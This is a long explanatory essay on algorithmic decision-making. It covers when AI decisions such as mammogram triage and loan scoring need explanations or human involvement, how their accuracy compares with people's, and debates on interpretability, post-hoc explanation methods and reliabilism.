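# Algorithmic decisions: when they need explaining, when a human must be involved, and how accurate they must be compared with people

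## The three questions and the terms they need

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to help officials and professionals make them. Banks use such systems to screen loan applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals to read scans, and carmakers to trigger emergency braking. Some systems follow rules that a person wrote, while many newer ones learned their rules from data. A *decision subject* is the person a decision is about, such as the applicant, defendant or patient. Three questions about these systems remain unsettled: when a decision must be explainable, when a human must take part in it, and whether the machine must be more accurate than the person it replaces.

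Breast screening raises all three questions. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two trained readers look at each scan and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests, and an arbitration process settles their disagreements. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), and the shortfall is forecast to be 40% in 2028. Fewer than 1% of scans show signs of cancer, so specialists spend most of their reading time on women who don't have it. Software could replace one of the two readers, or advise them. It could also sort the scans by risk and, in the most far-reaching version, clear the low-risk ones without anyone looking at them.

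*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study in which Moshina and colleagues ran a commercial system over 30,724 examinations from Norway's screening programme. Sending only the high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The study was retrospective, so its results did not affect any woman's care.

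The NHS has not gone that far. In November 2026 it began EDITH, a trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). At least one radiologist still reads every scan, and the NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the present method (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026). Women can tell their screening centre if they prefer that AI not be used on their images (University of Warwick, *EDITH Participant Information Sheet*, 2026).

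Suppose a programme did let software clear scans alone, and a woman whose scan was cleared learned a year later that she had cancer. She might ask why the software cleared it, and perhaps nobody could tell her. She might also say that a doctor should have looked. The programme would probably reply that the software misses fewer cancers than doctors do. That leaves open whether missing fewer is reason enough to use the software alone, and how many fewer it would have to miss.

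### From data to a decision

A learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The developers of a breast cancer screening system, for example, collect old mammograms for which they already know whether the woman had cancer. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers to bring the function's output closer to the known answers. The developers then freeze the numbers, and the function turns the pixels of any new scan into a score. The score ranks scans by how strongly they resemble those of women who had cancer. It need not be a probability, so a 7 on a scale of 1 to 10 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance of cancer.

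Nothing follows from a score until someone attaches an action to it. The usual device is a threshold. Scans that score above it go to a radiologist and the software clears the rest. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (2019), researchers scored 2,652 examinations from 1 to 10 and worked out what would happen if radiologists read only those above a given score. A threshold of 5 cut the reading by 47% but left out 7% of the true-positive examinations. A threshold of 2 cut the reading by only 17% and left out 1%. The model and the scores were the same in both cases. (About a quarter of these examinations showed cancer, far more than in any real screening population, so the workload savings would not carry over as they stand. The trade-off would.)

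People often choose thresholds for their effect on workload. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) tabulates the choices researchers made. Dahlblom and colleagues chose a score of 3 in advance because it would take about half of the examinations away from human readers, and chose another cut-off, 8.74, because it would generate as many consensus discussions as ordinary double reading. Elías-Cabot and colleagues used no cut-off and showed the software's output to both radiologists. A score can also have two thresholds. In a Swedish study from 2020 that *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* (2024) describes, women below a "rule-out" score went into a stream with no radiologist, while women above a "rule-in" score went on to enhanced assessment even though two radiologists had found nothing.

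A prediction is a claim about how things are or will be. To get from there to a decision, which commits someone to an action, one also needs a view of what the action is for. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) separate the steps in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, using the example of a public employment service. A model uses a jobseeker's features, such as age and care duties, to predict their chance of finding work within, say, three months. The algorithm then derives a recommendation from that prediction, such as a place on a training course, and a caseworker reviews it and picks the measure. A cut-off on the predicted chances may be enough if the service only wants as many people in work as possible. But even with a good prediction, it might not be enough if the service also wants to encourage particular groups to improve their qualifications.

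Jasmine Leonard, in a 2018 essay for the RSA, a British charity, goes further and argues that "automated decision systems" make predictions, not decisions, and that humans use those predictions to decide. This describes breast screening today fairly well, but it fits poorly once software clears scans below a threshold without anyone reading them. People then decide only once, when they set the threshold, for every woman whose scan will fall below it.

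### Counting the errors

A system that flags some cases and clears others can make two kinds of error. It produces a *false positive* when it flags a case that lacks the feature sought, such as a woman without cancer, and a *false negative* when it clears a case that has the feature. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the feature that the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of cases without it that the system clears.

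*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared Google's mammography system with the first of the two human readers on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. The table converts the study's rates into rounded counts for 10,000 women. The published detection rates imply that about 172 of these women had cancer.

| Per 10,000 women | First human reader | Software |
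| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers flagged (true positives) | 75 | 93 |
| Cancers missed (false negatives) | 97 | 79 |
| Women without cancer flagged (false positives) | 472 | 560 |
| Women without cancer cleared (true negatives) | 9,356 | 9,268 |
| Sensitivity | 43.7% | 54.1% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 94.3% |

Both sensitivities look low, partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough for cancers to surface that were faint or absent on the original scan. The software flagged 18 more cancers than the human reader, at the price of 88 more false alarms, or roughly five for each extra cancer. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to alarm a healthy woman, and arithmetic will not settle that. (In practice a second reader and arbitration would catch some of the false alarms before anyone called the woman back.)

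The table also shows why a single "accuracy" figure can mislead. Because cancer is rare, software that cleared every woman would be right 98.3% of the time while missing every cancer. The human reader was right 94.3% of the time and Google's system 93.6%. The rarity of cancer is also why about six in seven of the women either of them flagged did not have it.

Error rates depend on the threshold and the population as well as the model, so a sensitivity of 54% applies only to a particular combination of the three. When the researchers installed the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the incoming scans differed enough from the older ones that the threshold needed recalibration.

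### Opacity, and where the human stands

An *opaque system* is one whose individual outputs people cannot trace to understandable reasons, even with full access to it. For example, a modern image-reading model can contain millions of numbers, and an engineer who inspects all of them will still not learn why one scan scored 8 and another 3. A simple formula that a lender keeps confidential is secret rather than opaque, because people could understand it if the lender published it. The opposite of an opaque system is an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it gets from inputs to output.

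For the human's position there is a common three-way vocabulary, which Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, take over from Methnani and colleagues in their study of recruiters at a Danish job portal:

- With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. The Danish recruiters are an example: software suggests candidates, but the recruiter assesses them, can search for others, and is responsible for whom the company contacts.
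- With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Kaya and Bogers mention industrial robots.
- With the *human out of the loop*, nobody takes part in the single decision. This suits situations in which people lack the expertise, local knowledge or reaction time to respond well, as with collision detection.

One screening programme could contain all of these. Radiologists might read the high-risk scans themselves and supervise the software's handling of a middle group, while nobody looks at the rest. The labels describe only a human's position relative to each decision. People still influence the "out of the loop" scans, because they built the system, set its threshold and, ideally, audited its results. A human who is "in the loop" may also be bad at the job.

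### Separate questions that affect one another

Answering one of the three questions leaves the others open. Suppose a lender awards points for income, years in a job and a clean repayment record, adds them up, and lends to anyone above a fixed total. The model is fully interpretable, because any applicant could redo the sum, but no employee needs to handle the application, and the formula may predict repayment poorly. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017) gives an extreme example of transparency without accuracy, in which the length of a prison sentence is set by rolling a die. This would be transparent and demographically unbiased, but nobody would call it fair.

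The radiologist who works with an opaque detector is in the opposite situation. She is in the loop, because nothing happens to the patient until she decides. She can explain her own conclusion, but neither she nor the patient can learn why the software marked a particular patch of tissue.

A car's collision-avoidance system may need neither human involvement nor an explanation at the moment it acts, because a driver can't approve the braking or read a reason for it in a fraction of a second. Engineers may well want to reconstruct the event after a crash. The system does need a very low rate of both kinds of error, since missing a pedestrian can be fatal and braking hard for a shadow on a motorway can cause a crash.

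The three questions are independent but still connected. An explanation may help a human reviewer. For example, a radiologist who can see which part of an image drove the score can check that part. But Tschiatschek and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In that case, a rule requiring explanations could weaken the human check it was meant to support.

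How accurate the software has to be depends partly on how good the human reviewer is. If *s* is the software's sensitivity and *r* is the share of its misses that the reviewer catches, together they find *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* of the cancers. With Google's 54% and a reviewer who catches half of the misses (a number chosen only for illustration), the pair finds 77%. If the reviewer gets tired and accepts every result, *r* drops to zero and the pair finds 54%. The software would then need a sensitivity of 77% to find as many cancers as before. The formula leaves out the false alarms that a reviewer adds or removes.

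It also treats *r* as fixed, which is probably too optimistic. Kaya and Bogers report a finding by Dell'Acqua that experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was higher-quality. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". If it holds elsewhere, *r* may fall as *s* rises, and testing the software alone will be a poor guide to how accurate it is with a human overseer. Tschiatschek and colleagues show on a standard dataset that even when overseers may overrule only a limited number of recommendations, their interventions can significantly shift the overall outcome, and not necessarily towards what the policymakers who introduced the system wanted.

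### How the questions entered policy

The die comes from a 2017 roadmap that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote as a guide for people new to AI policy. All three questions appear in it, under separate headings. In the section on justice, Calo notes that citizens of the European Union could already ask for a human to be involved in consequential decisions by private firms, and that, as he read the law, a right to an explanation of adverse machine decisions was on its way. In the section on the use of force, he reports an international consensus that people should never give up "meaningful human control" over a decision to kill, but no agreement on what the phrase requires, such as whether monitoring is enough or a person must select the target.

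Calo discussed accuracy as part of safety. Members of Congress had argued for embracing driverless cars to the extent that they are, or become, safer than human drivers. Calo thought "safer than humans" an inadequate standard because it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with unaided humans or humans with the latest safety features, whether the cars must be safer overall or in all driving conditions, or how much safer they must be. Calo regarded these as questions of policy, not technology.

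The questions were not new even then. Calo's footnotes cite James Moor's 1979 paper "Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?" and Danielle Citron's 2008 article on due process in automated government decisions. Congress had taken up artificial intelligence more recently; Calo's search found no hearing on it in either house before 2016.

AI systems have since overtaken people at many tasks, but this has not settled the matter. Part of the reason is that people who demand an explanation or a human are often not complaining about error rates, so a lower error rate does not meet their demand. A good average accuracy can also hide a lot of variation. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review of studies published between 2015 and 2025, gives software working alone a pooled accuracy of 0.89, measured by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing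 and 1 is perfect. But the expected range in a new setting is 0.73 to 0.96. The review concludes that a screening programme must test the software on its own population before using it, and that the evidence needed to replace the radiologist outright does not yet exist.

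## What makes a decision interpretable

A lender might score loan applications with a formula. An applicant gets 2 points for every £1,000 of income and 1 point for every year at the same address, and loses 10 points for each missed payment. The lender approves anyone who reaches 60. A woman with an income of £30,000, one missed payment and eight years at her address scores 60 − 10 + 8 = 58, so the lender turns her down, and she asks for an explanation.

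A lender that refuses an applicant could give her the formula, a summary of what counted for and against her, some facts about the scoring system as a whole, or reasons why the refusal was right. People call all of these explanations, but they serve different purposes, and a lender can have some without the others. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) complain that researchers test most explanation methods on standard datasets, with no clear use or user in mind.

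### Four kinds of explanation

The formula is an *interpretable model*, and it explains the score completely because the score depends on nothing else. The applicant may discover that the missed payment was somebody else's. A developer can see that the formula ignores existing debts. A reviewer who learns something the formula leaves out can work out how many points it should be worth. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes this last point about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this, though they would if they could see the formula.

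A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied to the model afterwards. An example is that the missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 10 points. Even rough explanations can help developers find gross faults. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated only the type of X-ray machine. But the applicant and the reviewer usually can't run the model themselves, so they have to trust that the explanation matches it.

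*System-level transparency* would mean publishing what the score predicts, which past customers it was based on, how often it refuses people who would have repaid, and how to appeal. A regulator could use this to judge whether the lender should be using the system at all, and a reviewer would learn how much to trust a typical score. The applicant would still not know why she got 58, but this information can help people discuss whether the system is fair. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained to 30 people how an algorithm that Austria shelved before it went live would have sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work. The explanation covered the whole process, including the employee who confirms or corrects the result. Participants could then discuss whether the system was fair, and those who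 had understood it better did so in more detail.

A *justification* gives reasons why the refusal was right, which the formula doesn't do. The formula shows that a year at the same address is worth a point, but not why a nurse who moves for work should count as a worse risk. To justify the refusal, the lender would need evidence of how often people who score 58 default, and a judgement about what rate is too high. A reviewer needs a justification to defend the decision, and a developer needs one to choose the threshold. A refusal can also be justified without explaining the model. If the repayments would exceed what the applicant has left after rent, refusing her may be right however her score was calculated.

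### Attribution and counterfactuals

Two kinds of post-hoc explanation are especially common. *Feature attribution* divides a score among the inputs. One could list the terms of the points formula, +60, −10 and +8, but "60 points for income" means little when nobody applies with an income of zero. Attribution methods therefore usually start from a baseline, such as a comparison applicant's score, and divide the difference between the two scores among the inputs.

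| Comparison applicant | Their score | Income | Missed payment | Address | Her score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical approved applicant: £35,000, none missed, 5 years | 75 | −10 | −10 | +3 | 58 |
| Average of all applicants: £28,000, one missed, 5 years | 51 | +4 | 0 | +3 | 58 |

Her income counts against her in the first row and in her favour in the second. Both rows are correct, so an attribution is hard to interpret unless the lender also states who it compared her with.

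A *counterfactual explanation* states a change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant is 2 points short, so £1,000 more income would have been enough, as would two more years at the address, or £500 and one year. In general, if *f* is the score, *x* the application and *d* a measure of how different two applications are, the method is to find the *x*′ that makes *d*(*x*, *x*′) as small as possible while *f*(*x*′) ≥ 60. Someone has to choose *d*, which means deciding whether £1,000 is a bigger change than two years. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, for reasons that aren't in the lender's database. One applicant can easily work an extra shift, while another cares for a parent and can't. Counterfactuals also leave a lot out. The applicant wouldn't learn from these three that the missed payment took 10 points off her score.

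### The same loan with a neural network

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a large neural network, which also gives her 58. The lender could still give her the full rule, but it wouldn't help her because the network is opaque. According to Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, this is both because the network has so many operations and because individual operations don't stand for anything recognisable, such as income.

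Attribution is harder when a network's inputs interact. Suppose a missed payment lowers this network's score more when income is low. For the approved applicant with 75 points, reducing income to £30,000 lowers the score by 10 points and adding a missed payment lowers it by 4, but doing both lowers it by 20. The extra 6 points come from the combination. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averages each input's effect over the possible orders of the changes. If income changes first, it accounts for 10 points and the missed payment for 10. If the missed payment comes first, it accounts for 4 and income for 16. The averages are 13 for income and 7 for the missed payment, and if the address adds 3 points in any order, the total is 75 − 13 − 7 + 3 = 58.

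The total is exact, but the 13-point deduction for income comes from a reasonable convention for sharing out the 6 points, not from a step in the network's calculation. In practice the figure is often an estimate as well, because the number of combinations to run grows from eight with three inputs to more than a billion with thirty. Some of the combinations may also describe applicants unlike any in the training data. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple weighted sum to the network's scores for many slightly altered copies of the application. If the scores change abruptly near this applicant, the weights will depend on how much the copies differ from her application.

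Counterfactuals are more reliable because the lender can test them on the network. If it enters £31,000 and the network approves, then "£1,000 more would have been enough" is exactly true of the network. The lender can test the two extra years in the same way. It is much harder to show that no smaller change would have worked, because a search tries only some of the possible changes. The applicant also can't assume that £2,000 more would work, because a network's score can fall as income rises unless the developers have built it to prevent this.

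### Faithfulness

A post-hoc explanation is *faithful* if it matches how the output arose. Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes can't be perfectly faithful, because a simple explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, readers can't tell whether their own case is in the other 10%.

A stand-in can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. Whether its errors fall more heavily on one group is a separate question. The lender could make the same mistake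 if incomes are low in the applicant's postcode. A stand-in might use her postcode to predict the refusal, although the network never received it. The lender might then tell her that she was refused because of where she lives, and she might move house for nothing.

For images, the usual post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affected the output. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces nearly the same map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". A saliency map can show that a network ignored the relevant part of a scan, but not how the network used the parts that affected its output.

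The argument that explanations must be wrong seems to me-too-strong a claim if it covers every kind.

It works best against stand-ins that try to imitate the whole model. A single counterfactual does not imitate the model, and once the lender has tested it, it is true, though very incomplete.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

The lender would have little reason to use a network if a readable formula predicted just as well. Many people assume a formula can't. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* states the common view that larger and more complex models are harder to understand but generally perform better.

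Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data in which each column already means something. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted default equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

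Rudin's best-known example is weaker evidence than it looks. Three short rules based on age, sex and past offences have error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, on data from Broward County in Florida. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that secrecy and length bought no accuracy. It doesn't show that a complex learned model would have done no better. (Length has its own cost: if clerks mistype 1% of 130 entries, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain a mistake.)

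There is also a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. Rudin uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose error on a given dataset is within a small margin of the best. Because data are finite, many different models may fit them about equally well, and if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. This is a conjecture about typical datasets and may not hold for a particular one. Even when an accurate simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation.

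An interpretable model isn't unique either if many models fit the data equally well. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that models of similar accuracy can display quite different patterns. Suppose a formula that deducts 8 points for a missed payment fits the lender's data as well as one that deducts 10. With the 8-point deduction, the applicant would score 60 and get her loan. The formula the lender used is a faithful account of its decision, but the lender could have chosen the other formula and fit the data just as well.

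*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on two public-policy problems: finding Portuguese students at risk of failing, and finding high-value houses in Washington State for tax inspectors to visit. On both, the best black box was about one percentage point more accurate overall than the best interpretable model. But inspectors can visit only a quarter of the houses, so accuracy matters among the quarter ranked highest. In that quarter, 85% of the black box's picks really were high-value, compared with 78% of the best interpretable model's. There was no such gap for the students.

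Bell and colleagues also asked people who work in education and property to predict the models' outputs and name the most important input. The results did not differ significantly between black boxes and interpretable models, and participants rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree picked the input at the top of it. A model can therefore be classed as interpretable without its users understanding it. The survey is not good evidence that black boxes are as easy to check, because it took about ten minutes and nobody was asked to find a fault.

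Other comparisons mostly find small gaps. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024), Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues predicted which Danish students would finish their degrees. Ranking students by grade average achieved an area under the curve of at most 0.646. Logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the lender's formula, achieved 0.685, and a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, achieved 0.696. Logistic regression therefore provided most of the transformer's improvement over ranking by grades.

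Much recent work concerns *generalised additive models*, which fit a separate curve for each input and add up the results. The tenth year at an address can therefore count for less than the first. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven of these models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an additive model called the Explainable Boosting Machine scored 0.843, while boosted trees and neural networks scored 0.843 to 0.844.

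The Explainable Boosting Machine did less well in a broader test, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which ranked 16 types of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. The ratings imply that the top neural network would beat it about five times in six. Ratings of this kind count narrow and wide wins equally, so the size of the errors is more informative. The gap in error is real but not large. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14% less error than the Explainable Boosting Machine and 6% less than the top network.

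Much of the gap probably comes from interactions, which a model that treats each input separately can't capture. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that letting the Explainable Boosting Machine use pairs of inputs cut its typical error on bicycle hire data from 100 to 49. But the resulting surfaces were often so irregular that, in Koike's view, practitioners could not check them against what they know. Koike's own model allows only a simple hill or valley for each pair, and its error was 66. So there can be a trade-off between accuracy and ease of checking even among models that count as interpretable.

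Choosing an interpretable model also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably indicate which to choose. A lender would therefore have to try several. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should at least have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This seems sensible, because the accuracy gap is usually small but nobody can know its size in advance.

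### Why images and language differ

Much of the lender's data has already been interpreted by people, since "missed payments" means something before any model uses it. A single pixel in a mammogram means nothing on its own, so the model has to build its own features out of thousands of pixels, and a short formula that used five of them would be useless. A formula that gave each word a fixed number of points would also do badly, because "has missed a payment" and "has never missed a payment" differ by one word but mean opposite things. Images and text are full of such interactions, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where these occur. Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not match the computation that produced the answers.

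Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, but thinks networks can be made more interpretable without losing those gains. One design classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the similarities to determine the label, so the comparisons are part of the calculation. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. A radiologist could check a similar comparison by looking at both images. But the network learned its measure of similarity from data, so she could see which two patches it had matched and still not know why it rated them as similar.

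## Whether a proven track record can replace an explanation

A hospital that reads scans with an opaque network can't find out why one patient scored higher than another, but it can count how often the network was right. Some philosophers think that is enough. Buijsman, who disagrees, finds a common idea behind their arguments. In premises, it is roughly this:

1. A way of making decisions is acceptable if it leads to good outcomes often enough.
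2. If tests show that a system is accurate, using it will lead to good outcomes.
3. Requiring an explanation can mean using a less accurate system.
4. Therefore an organisation may use an opaque system that is accurate enough, for example as accurate as the people who now make the decision.

The first premise is close to what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a system of criminal trials is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, even though some verdicts will be wrong. People who think that anyone subject to a decision is entitled to reasons, whatever the outcome, will reject this premise. The third premise is true of only some problems, since the loss of accuracy is often small when the data are in a table with meaningful columns. Most of the dispute below is about the second premise.

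### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex London applied the argument to medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. This explanation was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was wrong, after many women had had the operation. London concludes, in a passage that Buijsman quotes, that putting explainability before accuracy is unwarranted "in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking", because less accurate systems lead to more missed diagnoses and needless tests.

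The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it sets a higher standard than most software meets. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then compare what happens. In a typical accuracy test, they run the software on old records, and nobody's treatment changes. Software that had passed a trial like a drug's would have a much better claim to be used without an explanation than software that had passed only a test on old records.

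Maya Krishnan argues more generally in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve those goals. For instance, auditors can check whether a lender's network discriminates by comparing its results for different groups, without looking inside it. This works well when the correct answer eventually becomes known, as it does with most missed cancers. It is harder with loans, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The auditors therefore can't directly count how many good applicants from each group it turned away.

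### What "reliable" means

The most developed version of the argument is *computational reliabilism*. According to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Most people trust their eyes on this basis. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the theory to medical software, using the example of an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. On this view, if the system is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

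Durán and Jongsma also doubt that an explanation would add much. If a second program explains the first, the doctor has to trust the second program, and may have no better reason to trust it than the first. This is a fair objection to untested post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a points formula that the doctor can work through on paper.

A system needs more than a good accuracy score to be reliable in their sense. Developers should also compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model. Methods of the same kind should have a history of working, and experts in the field should have judged the system sound. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) adds that reliability is more than a track record, because a reliable system tends to be right across the range of cases it might be used on, including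 new ones.

Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reported an area under the curve of 0.954. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because what makes someone a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and no body of knowledge connects these to the distance between a person's eyes.

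A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments and had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local clinicians thought best. Korean hospitals therefore could not simply rely on its American reputation, though the disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that no single indicator can guarantee reliability in every context, and that one that seemed compelling can become less so when new methods or evidence appear.

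This demanding definition protects the argument from some obvious counterexamples, but it makes "reliable" much harder to establish. Durán could dismiss the face classifier without knowing how it worked, because its only input was a face. Many systems use inputs that any expert would approve of but combine them badly. To judge such a system, experts may need to see how it combines them. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this. They include transparency among the indicators and at one point call it necessary, though not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

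They also say that a justified belief does not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable system flags a premature baby as likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Two doctors can trust this prediction completely and both want to be safe, yet one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

### The asthma case

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, as about one in ten did. Doctors could then treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit the others to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the team judged them unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, explains the decision by pointing to another of the methods, which produced readable rules. One of them was that patients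 with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

The pattern was real. Doctors considered pneumonia patients with asthma very high-risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. For both reasons, fewer of them died. The networks were trained on the same records and had presumably picked up the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see.

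In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using a generalised additive model, whose curves people can read. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that this model was as accurate as the best of the old networks, and that anyone could see it had also learned that asthma was protective.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of patients without asthma died and only 5% of those with it, but that 20% of the asthmatic patients would have died if sent home. A model learns from some of the records that asthma means a 5% risk, and the researchers test it on the rest. The asthmatic patients in those records also went to intensive care, and 5% of them died, so the model's prediction is exactly right. The 20% risk, which matters for deciding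 whom to send home, isn't in the data because the doctors didn't send these patients home.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) reports that an additive model containing the asthma pattern had an area under the curve of 0.853 on the 30% of records held back for testing. Nobody could tell from that score that the model had a dangerous fault. The researchers then removed the effect of asthma from the model. Because asthma did predict survival in those records, the safer model would probably score slightly lower on the same test, if its score changed at all.

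The error can be described without mentioning opacity. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) says the model was used to answer the wrong question. It estimated who would survive with the usual hospital care, while the doctors needed to know who would survive without it. On this view, editing the asthma term by hand fixes only one instance of the problem, because every other patient's outcome also reflects the treatment they had. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if developers added the missing variable behind the pattern and retrained the model, it would probably learn that asthma itself raises the risk. But *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that adding such variables may not be enough, because some of them, like treatment, are affected by the patient's condition and in turn affect the outcome.

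A defender of the reliability argument can therefore say that the researchers should have tested the decision itself. A trial in which the software chose who went home would have revealed the extra deaths, provided that it included enough people with asthma. This is right, and it makes the second premise much more plausible for systems that have been through such a trial. But a trial reveals the fault only after patients have been harmed, and a doctor who reads the rule can find it before then.

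Reading the rule helped only because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. The model in *Interpretability, Then What?* also predicted lower risk for people over 100, but physicians couldn't tell whether that pattern was real. They feared depriving old people of care they needed, but settling the question would have taken further causal studies.

### Accurate tools and accurate decisions

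Testing the software on the right question still isn't enough if a person makes the final decision. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it undermines a model's ability to generalise, which failed in the asthma case, and clinicians' ability to make good decisions with the model. Buijsman concentrates on the second concern. He argues that even if only outcomes matter, the accuracy of a tool is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it.

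To extend the earlier formula to people who also overrule correct answers, let *a* be the share of cases the software gets right, *p* the share of those in which the final decision is also right, and *q* the share of the software's errors that the person corrects. The final decisions are then right in *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q* of cases. Suppose the software is right 85% of the time, and its users accept 95% of its correct answers and fix half of its mistakes. Their final decisions are right 88.25% of the time. If the hospital buys software that is right 90% of the time, and the users still accept 95% of its correct answers but become less careful and fix only a fifth of its mistakes, the figure falls to 87.5%. This seems to be what happened to the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment who did worse with better software.

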